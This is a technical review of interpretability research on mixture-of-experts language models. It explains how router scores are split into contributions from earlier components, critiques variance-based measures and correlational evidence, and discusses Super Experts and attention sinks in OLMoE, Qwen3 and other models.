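Bandarkar and colleagues find experts that run more often when the model answers correctly, but their method doesn't explain what raised those experts' router scores. To find out, Li, Zhang and colleagues split each router score into parts, one for every earlier component of the model. Their method needs only ordinary runs of the model, and the parts add up exactly to the score.

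### Why a router score is a sum

The router's input is the normalised residual stream. Li, Zhang and colleagues number layers from 0, so at the router of layer $\ell$ the stream consists of the token embedding, the attention outputs of layers 0 to $\ell$ and the expert outputs of layers 0 to $\ell-1$:

$$u^\ell = x^0 + \sum_{c=0}^{\ell} a^c + \sum_{c=0}^{\ell-1} m^c$$

This sum has 32 terms in the last layer of OLMoE and 96 in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paper's formula starts both of its sums at layer 1, which must be a slip, because the paper's results include layer 0.

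A router score is a dot product, so it can be split over a sum. The only obstacle is the normalisation, because its divisor depends on all the terms together. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 4). Its root mean square is 3.54, so normalising it gives (0.85, 1.13). Normalising the two parts separately would give (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), which have the wrong sum and are the same size, even though the second part was larger.

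Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore divide every part by the root mean square of the whole stream in the original run. The contribution of a component with output $y$ to the score of expert $n$ is then

$$s_n(y) = r_n \cdot \frac{\gamma^\ell \odot y}{\mathrm{RMS}(u^\ell)}$$

To apply this to a prompt:

1. Run the model and save the embedding, every attention and expert output, and the divisor at each router.
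2. Choose a receiving layer. Multiply each saved output by that layer's $\gamma^\ell$ and divide it by that layer's divisor.
3. Take the dot product of each result with every routing vector in the layer.
4. Check that the contributions to each expert add up to its recorded router score, apart from rounding.

The split is exact for the run that produced it, although Li, Zhang and colleagues call the fixed divisor an approximation. Researchers introduce error only when they use the split to predict what would happen without a component, because deleting the component would also change the divisor.

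### An example with three experts

Suppose a layer has three experts and selects one, and only three earlier components contribute to its router scores. The scoring variance of a component is the variance of its contributions over the $N$ experts in the layer:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(s_n(y) - \bar s(y)\big)^2$$

where $\bar s(y)$ is the average contribution.

| Component | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Scoring variance |
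|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.007 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Earlier expert layer | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.287 |
| Router score | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.260 |

Expert 2 has the highest score. Attention raises all three scores by the same amount, so its contribution has a variance of 0 across the experts, and removing it would not change the ranking. Without the earlier expert layer, the scores would be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and expert 1 would have the highest score.

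Deleting the expert layer would also change the divisor, but this can't alter the order of the scores. If the divisor fell by a fifth, the scores would become 0.625, 0.5 and 0.375, so expert 1 would still have the highest score and only the gate weights would differ.

This is no longer true if the router adds a constant bias to each expert's score, as in the router that *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes as standard. The bias doesn't come from any earlier component, and it doesn't grow when the divisor shrinks. With a bias of 0.12 for expert 2, that expert would win by 0.52 to 0.50 with the old divisor and lose by 0.62 to 0.625 with the new one.

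Adding the same amount to every score also leaves softmax gate weights unchanged. In a model that uses a sigmoid, such as GLM-4.5-Air, a component with zero variance can still change the selected experts' gate weights, though not which experts the router selects.

### Heads, source tokens and individual experts

The same algebra works at a finer scale. An attention layer's output is a sum over its heads, and each head's output is a sum over the tokens it draws on:

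$$a^c = \sum_{h}\sum_{p \le i} A^{h}_{i,p}\, W^{h}_O v^{h}_p$$

Here $i$ is the current position, $p$ is the same or an earlier position, $A^h_{i,p}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $p$, and $W^h_O v^h_p$ is the vector the head would copy from $p$ if that weight were 1. An expert layer's output is likewise a sum of gate-weighted expert outputs. So in the prompt about Canada's capital, a researcher could calculate how much of a layer-21 expert's score at the final "of" came from one attention head copying from "Canada", or from one expert in layer 12. Li, Zhang and colleagues note that the score could be split further, down to single neurons, but leave this for later work.

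The method is called recursive in the sense that it keeps dividing sums into smaller sums. It does not follow causes back through the model. The split covers only direct effects, with attention weights and gate weights fixed at their values from the run. Suppose an early expert's output caused a head in layer 10 to attend to "Canada", and the head's output then raised the score of an expert in layer 21. The split would credit that contribution to the head and none of it to the early expert.

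### When scoring variance misleads

Variance is a sensible measure of influence in some ways. It is zero only when a component contributes equally to all experts, and doubling a component's output quadruples its variance. But variance is computed separately for each component, so it doesn't account for components that cancel. If one component contributes (1, −1) to two experts' scores and another contributes (−1, 1), each has a variance of 1, but their contributions sum to zero.

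A better measure of a component's share would be the covariance between its contributions and the full router scores, divided by the variance of the full scores. These shares add up to 1. In the three-expert example, the earlier expert layer gets 104% and the embedding gets −4%, because the embedding adds slightly more to the score of expert 1, which the router does not select. The two components that cancel each have zero covariance with the full scores.

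A component can also have a large variance without changing which experts the router selects. Suppose a layer selects two of four experts, and the rest of the stream gives them scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. A component that adds (3, 3, −3, −3) has a variance of 9, but the router would have selected the first two experts anyway. A component that adds (0, −0.6, 0.6, 0) has a variance of only 0.18, but it replaces the second expert with the third.

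Influence on selection is better measured using an expert's distance from the cutoff. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) defines an expert's routing margin as its score minus the $k$-th highest score among the other experts, which is the score it has to beat. In the three-expert example, expert 2 beats expert 3 by 0.9. The earlier expert layer contributes 0.8 of this margin, the embedding 0.1 and attention nothing. However, removing the earlier expert layer would leave expert 2 with a margin of −0.1 instead of the +0.1 that this split suggests, because expert 1 would replace expert 3 as the closest rival. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation ignores such changes of rival.

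Li, Zhang and colleagues tested how well variance predicts a component's effect on the ranking. For each expert in layer 1 of OLMoE, they set its contributions to a later layer's router scores to zero and measured how many places the selected experts moved in the ranking on average. The rank correlation between an expert's scoring variance and this movement was 0.60 for layer 5, 0.71 for layer 10 and 0.58 for layer 15. Variance is therefore a reasonable rough guide to which components affect the ranking. But this movement includes swaps within the selected set, so it doesn't show how often the set itself changed.

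### Large outputs that routers ignore

The size of a component's output limits its scoring variance but doesn't determine it. In OLMoE, deep layers tend to produce the largest outputs, but some of the earliest layers are among those with the highest scoring variance.

A router responds to only a few directions in the stream. OLMoE's stream has 2,048 entries, but each layer has 64 routing vectors. A vector perpendicular to all 64 (after multiplying them by $\gamma^\ell$) adds nothing to that layer's router scores, however long it is. Such vectors form a subspace of at least 1,984 dimensions. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) uses this to divide the stream at each layer into a part that affects the router scores and a part that can't.

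They then trained simple classifiers on each part in six models, including OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Classifiers trained on the part that affects the scores predicted the layer's top-scoring expert about 99% of the time, but the next layer's top expert only about 35% of the time. Classifiers trained on the part that doesn't affect the scores predicted the next layer's top expert about 65–75% of the time. A component that contributes nothing to the scores in layer 5 could therefore contribute a lot in layer 6, so researchers have to repeat the split for every receiving layer.

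Ye and colleagues interpret their result to mean that experts convert content into the signal that controls the next router. That may happen, but the ignored part was already in the stream before the layer's experts ran, so the next router may just respond to different directions in the stream.

### Promotion and inhibition

A component's contribution to an expert can be positive or negative. Li, Zhang and colleagues say that a positive contribution promotes the expert and a negative one inhibits it. To summarise a whole layer, they calculate an average positive score (APS) and an average negative score (ANS):

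$$\mathrm{APS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max(s_n(y), 0), \qquad \mathrm{ANS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \min(s_n(y), 0)$$

The earlier expert layer in the example has an APS of 0.33 and an ANS of −0.13. Keeping the two scores separate prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling out in the average.

However, a positive contribution to an expert's score doesn't necessarily favor that expert, because other experts' scores may rise more. The earlier expert layer adds 0.1 to expert 3's score but 0.9 to expert 2's, so expert 3's share of a softmax over all three experts falls from 0.30 to 0.24. In the same example, attention has an APS of 0.3 but doesn't promote any expert.

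Li, Zhang and colleagues report that promotion tends to be local, reaching mostly nearby layers, while inhibition reaches further. The sum of APS and ANS is the component's average contribution across experts. Subtracting this average from every contribution leaves only the differences between experts, and the positive and negative averages then become equal in size for every pair of layers. All of the asymmetry between promotion and inhibition therefore comes from the average, which affects neither which experts are selected nor their softmax gate weights. The finding describes a real pattern in the scores, but it doesn't show that routers use local promotion and distant inhibition to select experts.

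Qwen3-30B-A3B seems to be an extreme case. Judging by the colour scales of the paper's charts, the ANS of its attention layers reaches about −4, while their APS stays below roughly 0.3. So some attention layer must lower the average score in a later layer by more than 3, which doesn't affect which experts the router selects.

It's also unclear how well the reported pattern supports the summary. In OLMoE, attention's negative scores come mainly from layer 0 and between nearby layers. Those between nearby layers would suggest local inhibition. Attention's positive scores come from layers 0 and 1. Among expert layers, layers 1 and 4 contribute both unusually positive and unusually negative scores.

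The sign of a contribution to a single expert's score is more useful after the researcher subtracts the average. In the example, the earlier expert layer's contribution to expert 3 becomes −0.1, which agrees with the fall in that expert's softmax share.

### What contributes to routing in four models

Li, Zhang and colleagues applied the split to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral. They took random samples from C4, a large collection of web text, and kept the first 32 tokens of each. They used 1,000 samples for the embeddings and 5,000 for the attention and expert layers. For each token, they calculated the scoring variance of every component at every later router, then averaged over tokens and samples.

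The main averages exclude the first token of each sample because its scores behave very differently from those of later tokens. The suspected cause is that expert outputs are unusually large at the first position, which would change the divisor in the normalisation.

The token embedding has a high scoring variance in the first two expert layers, but its influence falls quickly after that. The divisor probably causes part of this drop. The embedding never changes, so if the stream grows tenfold, the embedding's contributions shrink to a tenth and their variance to a hundredth.

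Li, Zhang and colleagues also plotted the embeddings' contributions and found that words of the same part of speech tended to cluster. This is a weak form of grammatical routing, since an embedding can't reflect context. A word's embedding favours the same experts in a given layer wherever the word occurs, and only the divisor differs. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) uses a different method and reaches a similar conclusion, that token identity dominates routing in the input layers but not in the middle ones.

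**Expert layers usually outweigh attention layers.** In OLMoE, attention layers influence the routers of layers 0 to 3 more than earlier expert layers do. The highest variance from attention comes from layer 0 at the router in the same layer, and it fades at deeper routers. After layer 3, expert-layer outputs usually have the higher variance. The conference website lists the paper as *Understanding Routing Mechanism in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, and the abstract there omits "usually", which makes the claim too strong given the first four layers.

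Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that expert outputs have more influence than attention outputs because they are larger after normalisation and point in directions specific to each expert, while attention mostly recombines what is already in the residual stream. Size can't be the full explanation, because they also show that large outputs don't necessarily have high variance.

Attention can still be important for routing despite this result. Information about "Canada" can reach the final "of" only through attention. If an expert in layer 10 then processes it and writes a vector that raises another expert's score in layer 21, the method credits the layer-10 expert. The samples are also short, so attention has at most 31 earlier tokens to draw on and may contribute less than it would in a long document.

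**A few layers influence many later ones.** The influence of most OLMoE layers fades with distance, but layers 1 and 4 have an unusually strong influence on many later routers, though its strength rises and falls from layer to layer. Li, Zhang and colleagues trace this influence to one expert in each layer, M1E9 (expert 9 in layer 1) and M4E14. They suggest that routing vectors in different layers partly line up, so the same output can raise the scores of particular experts in many later layers.

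These patterns were similar on mathematical reasoning text. They also persisted when OLMoE's router selected 4, 16 or all 64 experts instead of the usual 8. The result with all 64 is surprising because no selection takes place, and it suggests that the stripes come from the experts' outputs and the routing vectors rather than from which experts process a token.

In another test, Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced the lowest-ranked selected expert with the next-ranked expert, or with the lowest-scoring one in the layer. This barely changed the charts either, which they attribute to redundancy among the selected experts. But the charts are averages over thousands of samples, so they could look the same even if many individual tokens went to different experts in later layers.

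All these results describe web text or mathematics in general. To find out why a router selects an expert that helps supply a fact, a researcher would have to split that expert's score on the factual prompts. For expert 69 in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, this would mean comparing 90 contributions at the last position of each prompt (if layers are numbered from 0).

### Attention heads

Li, Zhang and colleagues examined individual heads in OLMoE (256 heads) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (432 heads). In OLMoE, the heads with the highest scoring variance at the router of their own layer are mostly in layers 0 and 1. Many heads contribute negative scores to most experts, while a few, such as head 15 in layer 7, contribute mostly positive ones. As with whole layers, a general shift in one direction doesn't affect which experts the router selects.

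They then asked whether heads with a known function also influence routing. They used the indirect-object task, in which the model should complete prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work on a dense model had identified "name mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the end of the prompt, and "negative name mover" heads, which make the model less likely to predict that name.

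Li, Zhang and colleagues used path patching to find these heads in OLMoE. This method changes what a head sends along one route, in this case its direct contribution to the logits, and measures how the difference between the two names' logits changes. They found name movers in layers 12 and 13 and negative name movers in layer 13. They then calculated how much each head's copying from each name contributed to the last layer's router scores.

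Heads involved in the task had higher scoring variance than idle heads. Name movers stood out when copying from "Mary" but had very little influence through the first "John". Negative name movers had more influence through the second "John".

Some of this follows from how the heads work. A head's contribution is proportional to its attention weight, so the variance of that contribution is proportional to the square of the weight. Unlike idle heads, name movers attend strongly to the name they copy. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that the variances closely resemble the attention weights, though some heads in early and middle layers attend to a name without influencing the last router much.

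The effects are also tiny. The chart's scale ends at a variance of roughly 0.0006, or a typical difference of about 0.02 between experts' scores. In comparison, OLMoE's most influential expert layers have a scoring variance above 0.4, or a typical difference of more than 0.6. A head that copies "Mary" could change which of two nearly tied experts is chosen, but it would rarely affect the choice otherwise.

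### Where the models differ

The stripes vary most between models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has many, and they come from attention layers as well as expert layers. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Mixtral have fewer, and some of these are layers with only somewhat more influence than their neighbours.

Experts in these models also differ in how far their influence extends. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, expert 68 in layer 1 strongly affects the next layer but has little effect beyond it, while expert 92 in layer 2 remains influential through the rest of the model. The influence of several experts in the middle and late layers grows across the following layers and then fades.

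In 2025, Su and colleagues identified some of these as "super experts" because their outputs are extremely large. A super expert doesn't always have much influence on routing. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one ranks 55th in its layer by scoring variance at the next router, and another ranks 7th.

Measuring an expert's influence on only the next router can miss its effect on later ones. Mixtral's super expert, expert 3 in layer 1, has the least influence of the eight experts on the next router, but its influence is high from layer 28 to layer 31, at the end of the model.

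Li, Zhang and colleagues also report that negative average scores are generally larger than positive ones, with Mixtral as an apparent exception. DeepSeek-V2-Lite may be another, since the scale for its attention layers runs to about 1.0 for positive scores but only −0.3 for negative ones. The variances are hard to compare between models, because a variance of 0.3 matters more in a model whose router scores are close together. Dividing each variance by the variance of the model's full router scores would make the comparison fairer.

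### How many features a routing decision draws on

We can know that layer 4 raised an expert's score without knowing what in the text caused the increase. To study this, Lasy and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to approximate each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each direction, or feature, corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a function call in Python.

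GPT-OSS-20B has 32 experts per layer and selects four. Their dictionaries for this model contain 131,072 features, and about 128 are active on each token in the main version. For every expert, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the active features whether the router would select that expert. They then repeated this with fewer features kept per token.

They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted selections that were correct and the share of actual selections that the classifier found. A perfect classifier scores 1. With four of 32 experts selected, always predicting "selected" would score about 0.22. The last row gives results for predictions from the current and previous tokens alone.

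| Features kept per token | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.183 | 0.260 | 0.185 | 0.089 | 0.280 |
| 8 | 0.235 | 0.380 | 0.267 | 0.249 | 0.617 |
| 32 | 0.490 | 0.640 | 0.632 | 0.414 | 0.749 |
| 128 | 0.569 | 0.702 | 0.730 | 0.439 | 0.789 |
| None (two tokens) | 0.535 | 0.511 | 0.356 | 0.406 | 0.411 |

A single feature is nearly useless to the classifier. In layer 12, the classifier needs 32 features to get most of the way to its best score, but in layer 20 it reaches 78% of its best score with eight. The last row also fits the finding that embeddings matter in early layers. In layer 4, knowing two tokens is almost as good as knowing all the features, but in layer 12 it is only about half as good.

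Lasy and colleagues conclude that routing depends on many distinct concepts, but their numbers are probably better read as an upper limit on how many features a decision needs. They don't specify which features they kept. If they kept the most active ones, the features that matter for routing might be few but weakly active, and the classifier would receive them only once the list was long enough. In a separate test with a fixed set of features for each expert, the gains slowed after about 50 features, which they interpret as a sign that many features carry the same information.

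They also took the 20 most relevant features for each expert and grouped them by meaning. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 groups in layer 20 of GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 under random assignment. This shows that an expert handles many kinds of input, but each decision may still involve only a few features. For example, the router could select the same expert because of a spice in one sentence and a line of C++ in another.

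The classifiers can't reproduce the routing perfectly, because the dictionaries describe the stream before the layer's attention step, while the router's input includes the attention output. Dictionary quality also matters, but it is only part of the explanation. In layer 16, the dictionary leaves 19% of the variation in the stream unexplained, the most of any layer tested. A classifier using that dictionary's features scores only 0.439, while one using the 128 largest entries of the stream itself scores 0.559. But layer 4 has the second-worst score even though its dictionary is the best of the five, with less than 4% unexplained.

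Ye and colleagues predicted the top-scoring expert about half the time using only the 2% of stream entries that are largest on average, about 40 numbers in OLMoE. With a random 2% of entries, the predictions were right only 2–3% of the time. They describe the large entries as causally sufficient to drive routing, but a classifier can show only that these entries contain information about the choice. The result is compatible with the idea that routing draws on many features, because a single entry can combine many features and 40 entries are not a small number of influences.

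## Testing whether an earlier component controls later routing

Splitting a router score shows how much each earlier component contributed to it in one run. To say that a component controls later routing, we need to know what the router would have selected without it. Much of the published evidence is weaker and shows only that certain experts in different layers tend to run on the same tokens.

### Association without influence

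Suppose half the tokens in a text are digits. The router in layer 1 sends a digit to expert A with probability 0.9, and the router in layer 2 sends it to expert B with probability 0.9. For any other token, both probabilities are 0.1. Each expert then runs on half of all tokens, and both run on 41% (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01). B therefore runs on 82% of the tokens that A runs on, compared with 50% of all tokens.

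Neither expert influences the other here, because both routers are just responding to digits. On digit tokens, B runs 90% of the time whether or not A ran. If an experimenter blocked A on every token, B would still run on half of them.

The association also grows as the routing probabilities get closer to 0 and 1. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, B follows A 98% of the time, even though A still has no influence on B.

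### How strongly the choices of different layers depend on each other

Researchers often measure this dependence with mutual information, the number of bits that one layer's choice reveals about another's:

$$I = \sum_{i,j} P(i,j) \log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

Here $P(i,j)$ is the share of tokens for which one layer chooses $i$ and the other chooses $j$. In the digit example, where each choice is whether the expert runs, the mutual information is 0.32 bits out of a possible 1.

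In trained models, the dependence is strong. *Read-ME* (2024) found that the pair of experts chosen in Mixtral's second-to-last layer almost determines the pair chosen in the last. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) compared the sets of experts selected in 24 layers of a model. Selections in layers 1 to 7 had high mutual information with each other, while those in layers around 11 had less with both early and late layers.

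These estimates can be too high when there are many possible sets. If every token in a sample had a unique set of experts in each layer, the formula would give the strongest possible dependence, even if the sets were random. The second paper uses its estimates mainly for qualitative comparison, which seems wise.

Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, discuss when two layers' choices would be independent. They treat each choice as a random draw with probabilities that depend only on the router's input. Given the inputs to both routers, the draws are independent. Averaged over the data, the probability of choosing $i$ in layer $\ell$ and $j$ in the layer before is

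$$P(i,j) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p_i(x^{\ell})\; p_j(x^{\ell-1})\,\big]$$

This equals the product of the two separate probabilities only if $p_i$ and $p_j$ are uncorrelated across the data. In the digit example they are correlated, since both are high for digits and low for everything else.

Gu and colleagues then argue that layers with separate routers should choose experts almost independently, because the routers start from unrelated random weights and stay unrelated for a while, so their decision boundaries should be unrelated too. But this doesn't follow if features of the text are correlated. One router could respond to digits and the other to short tokens, using perpendicular routing vectors, and their choices would still be correlated because digits tend to be short.

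Their measurements also contradict the argument, at least for a trained model. They trained a 24-layer model with 16 experts per layer and recorded the top-scoring expert for each token. Expert numbers are arbitrary, so they first matched each expert with the one in the next layer that most often shared its tokens. With separate routers, consecutive layers chose matching experts for 62% of tokens, compared with about 6% expected by chance. When blocks of four layers shared a router, this rose to 85.6%.

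We can't use the conditional independence to determine whether A influences the choice of B either. A's output could only affect the router in layer 2 by changing that router's input, so once we hold the input fixed, the two choices are independent whether or not A had any influence.

*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) aims to strengthen the dependence during training. It adds a loss that rewards a high product of the routing probabilities of two experts in adjacent layers, and it describes the resulting sequences of experts as stable pathways. But training can raise this product just by making each router more decisive, as in the digit example, without the earlier expert affecting the later choice.

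*Layerwise Recurrent Router for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) adds a small recurrent network that passes information directly from each layer's router to the next. Mutual information between layers rises, as expected, but it still measures their total association, not just the part that passes through this connection.

### What a test of control needs

A convincing test would go roughly as follows:

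1. Choose an earlier component and a later expert using one set of prompts, and test them on another.
2. Remove the component's output and run the rest of the model again. Record how often the later router still selects the expert, and how far the expert's score is from the cutoff. This is the total effect on routing.
3. Repeat with other components from the same layer, ideally ones that run equally often and write equally long vectors.
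4. Go back to the original run and subtract the component's contribution only from the later router's scores. This is the direct effect.
5. If the claim is also about answers, repeat step 2 while forcing later layers to use their original experts and gate weights. Whatever loss remains did not come from routing.

In the digit example, step 2 would show no change when the experimenter removed A. None of the studies below includes all five steps.

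### Expert 9 in layer 1 of OLMoE

When Li, Zhang and colleagues zeroed the contributions of layer-1 experts to later router scores, they were carrying out step 4. They calculated the resulting movement in the ranking as

$$\mathrm{AARV} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{e \in \text{top-}K} \big|\mathrm{rank}_{\text{before}}(e) - \mathrm{rank}_{\text{after}}(e)\big|$$

AARV stands for average absolute ranking variation, and $K$ is the number of experts selected. Suppose a router selects two of four experts, whose scores are 2.0, 1.6, 1.3 and 0.2. If an earlier component added 0.6 to the second expert's score, removing that contribution lowers the score to 1.0 and drops the expert to third place. The router would then select a different pair. Of the two experts originally selected, one moves one place and the other does not move, so the AARV is 0.5.

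If the component instead supplied 0.6 of the first expert's score, the top two experts would swap places. The AARV would double to 1, but the router would still select the same pair.

Li, Zhang and colleagues found that M1E9, the expert behind much of layer 1's persistent influence, had by far the largest effect on the routers of layers 5, 10 and 15. The other 63 experts in the layer barely changed the ranking. They are good controls, although they aren't matched to M1E9 by how often they run or by the length of their output vectors.

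The size of the effect shows that M1E9 changes which experts run on at least some tokens. OLMoE runs the eight highest-ranked experts, and if the same eight only changed order, the AARV could not exceed 4. The chart's scale runs to 7, so M1E9's largest value is presumably between 6 and 7.

It's less clear how many tokens this affects. The scoring variances of individual OLMoE experts reach almost 6 on one chart, while those of whole layers stay below about 0.6 on another. Most likely, the figures for individual experts cover only the tokens on which the expert ran. If so, M1E9 might strongly reorder later rankings on a small share of tokens and have no effect on the rest.

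### Does M1E9 control M4E14?

In an appendix, Li, Zhang and colleagues try to explain why layers 1 and 4 both have so much influence on later routers. They test M1E9 and M4E14. For comparison, they also test M1E18, which has the second-highest scoring variance in layer 1 at the layer 10 router.

They ablate each expert in two ways. In one, they subtract the expert's contributions from later router scores but restore the original outputs of the expert layers. In the other, they replace the expert's output with zeros and leave the later scores alone.

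| Expert | Contributions subtracted, layer outputs restored | Output replaced with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| M1E9 | Layer 1's strong influence disappears | The strong influence of layers 1 and 4 disappears |
| M4E14 | Layer 4's strong influence disappears | Layer 4's disappears and layer 1's becomes faint |
| M1E18 | Both remain | Both remain |

The middle column shows that each layer's influence comes mostly from one expert. It can't show whether one expert controls the other, because restoring the layer outputs blocks any downstream effects.

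The last column shows that when M1E9 writes nothing, layer 4 also loses its influence on later routers, which is the evidence for control. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that M1E9 "first activates M4E14", and that both experts must then be present to strongly influence layer 5 and beyond.

The first half of this claim is plausible. It most naturally means that without M1E9's output, the router in layer 4 no longer selects M4E14. But the paper also says this ablation does not change the routing decisions. If the ablation kept M4E14 running, M1E9 must have affected M4E14's output rather than whether the router selected it. Reporting how often the router selects M4E14 with and without M1E9's output would show which happened, but the appendix gives only charts of scoring variance.

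The second half, that M1E9 also depends on M4E14, looks like a side effect of normalisation. Layer 1's contribution to a later router score depends on its output, the later layer's fixed weights, and the root mean square of the whole residual stream at that point. Silencing an expert in layer 4 cannot change layer 1's output. If Li, Zhang and colleagues measured contributions by their own formula, only a change in the root mean square, which is the formula's divisor, could have reduced layer 1's influence.

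For example, the divisor would have to double for the variance to fall to a quarter. Perhaps M4E14 normally cancels part of a large vector in the stream, so silencing it makes the stream longer. But a larger divisor doesn't change the ranking of the experts, so M1E9 could be just as important for selection as before. The same problem might explain some of layer 4's lost influence after M1E9 is silenced, which is another reason to count selections directly.

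### Super Experts

Experts 68 and 92, which stood out in the early layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, are both on the list of "Super Experts" that Su, Li and colleagues compiled for a different reason in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025). The list includes expert 82 in layer 3, which also influences all later routers, but less strongly than expert 92.

Su and colleagues looked for experts that write extremely large numbers to the residual stream. For each expert, they recorded the largest entry in its output over a sample of text. To count as a Super Expert, an expert must satisfy three conditions:

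- its value is in the top 0.5% of all experts in the model
- its value is more than a tenth of the highest value in the model
- it is in one of the layers where the stream's own extreme values form.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three Super Experts reach 744, 540 and 430, while the next expert reaches 63.5. Mixtral has one Super Expert, which reaches 5,600, while the next expert reaches 302. The same experts stood out on web text, mathematics, code and Chinese exam questions, and further training after pretraining didn't change which experts they were.

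These experts have much of their effect at the first token of the text. In Qwen3, the router gives them exceptionally high scores on that token, and they add very large values to its stream. Attention heads at later positions then direct most of their attention to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. This token often carries little useful information, but the model seems to depend on it as a place to send attention.

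To test this dependence, Su and colleagues skipped the Super Experts whenever the router selected them, with no replacement. They compared this with skipping the same number of random experts, chosen from the whole model or from the same layers. The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B with its extended reasoning switched off were as follows, with perplexity measuring how badly the model predicts ordinary text:

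| Experts skipped | Average accuracy, nine tasks | School maths problems | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 89.6% | 8.70 |
| Three Super Experts | 55.0% | 42.4% | 59.86 |
| Three random experts | 70.4% | 89.8% | 8.71 |
| Three random experts from the same layers | 70.2% | 89.6% | 8.70 |

With extended reasoning on, accuracy on a set of harder maths problems fell from 88% to 1.4%, and the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Attention to the first token fell by about 90% in most layers. This is very strong evidence that the model depends on these three experts out of 6,144, but not that they store any particular knowledge.

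Su and colleagues do not report how the selection of experts in later layers changes. It probably changes a great deal, since later tokens receive different information once attention no longer goes to the first token. An expert could therefore affect the routing of a token it never processed. Splitting that token's router score by component would attribute this influence to the attention heads, because the Super Experts wrote to the first token's residual stream and not necessarily to the later token's.

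Some Super Experts could have a large total effect on routing despite their low scoring variance, because Li, Zhang and colleagues exclude the first token from their main averages.

The lowest-ranked Super Expert's rank may have a simpler explanation. Li, Zhang and colleagues place DeepSeek-V2-Lite's two Super Experts in layers 2 and 3, while Su and colleagues place the same expert numbers (54 and 38) in layers 3 and 4. The two papers agree on the layers for Qwen3 and Mixtral. If they only number DeepSeek-V2-Lite's layers differently, the mismatch doesn't explain the low rank. But if Li, Zhang and colleagues looked one layer too early, they ranked the wrong experts, which could be why one came only 55th out of 64.

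Su and colleagues list no Super Experts for OLMoE, so it's unclear whether M1E9 and M4E14 would qualify. The two do resemble Qwen3's three Super Experts in one way. Su and colleagues found that those experts build up Qwen3's extreme values gradually over layers 1, 2 and 3, each adding to what the previous one wrote.

Super Experts can also mislead experiments that trace a fact. Silencing one would spoil the answer to almost any question, so an experimenter who included one by accident might wrongly conclude that it specializes in the fact being traced. Bandarkar and colleagues avoid this problem in Qwen3 because they leave out the first six expert layers.

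The problem may not exist in every model. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash use a learned bias to absorb the surplus attention. It also reports that the developers of LongCat-Flash added training losses to suppress attention sinks and extreme values.

### Do attention heads steer experts in Qwen1.5-MoE?

Li, Wang and colleagues claim that attention heads guide the selection of experts according to meaning. Their abstract cites a correlation of 0.68 between heads and experts, but the body of the paper gives this as the correlation between expert 10 in layer 18 and expert 59 in layer 20. "Expert 10" is probably a misprint for "head 10", because the paper's table of important components lists head 10 in layer 18, but not expert 10 in that layer, for the relations it covers. They also report a correlation of 0.62 between head 15 and expert 20, both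 in layer 23.

Li, Wang and colleagues call these "temporal correlations" but don't specify which two quantities they correlated, or over how many prompts or tokens. They report p < 0.001 for 0.68 and p < 0.01 for 0.62. If they used the usual two-sided test with the same number of observations for both, and reported the strictest significance level each result passed, that number was between 20 and 24. This is a small sample for choosing pairs from a model with 1,440 routed experts, even if they considered only the most important experts.

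As in the digit example, a head and an expert could both respond to country names without either affecting the other. Li, Wang and colleagues recognise that correlation doesn't prove causation and report three further experiments.

Suppressing head 12 in layer 19 while the model answered questions reduced the average gate weight of the top four experts by 54% and the model's MRR by 29%.

The drop in gate weight is possible only because the softmax in their formula covers all 60 routed experts. If the four weights always summed to 1, their average would always be 0.25. A 54% drop means that the scores of the originally selected experts fell by at least about 0.8 on average relative to the others. That would be remarkable for one head. In OLMoE, even the most influential expert layers typically change the differences between experts' scores by only a little over 0.6. (The models differ, of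 course, and the effect may have built up over several layers.)

A lower gate weight also doesn't show that the router selected different experts, because the same four could have run with less weight. Li, Wang and colleagues don't report how often the selection changed or in which layers they measured the weights.

The larger problem is that they report no control heads. We don't know how suppressing a random head in layer 19, or another equally active head, would affect the gate weights or the MRR. The head they chose is among their three most important for birthplaces, so suppressing it should lower the MRR on birthplace questions even if routing stays the same. Step 5 above would separate the two effects.

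**Forcing an expert.** They then made expert 59 in layer 20 run regardless of its router score, which recovered "85% of the original MRR". The wording suggests the head was still suppressed. If so, the MRR rose from 71% of its original value to 85%, recovering about half of the loss. If they meant 85% of the loss, the MRR would have returned to about 96% of the original.

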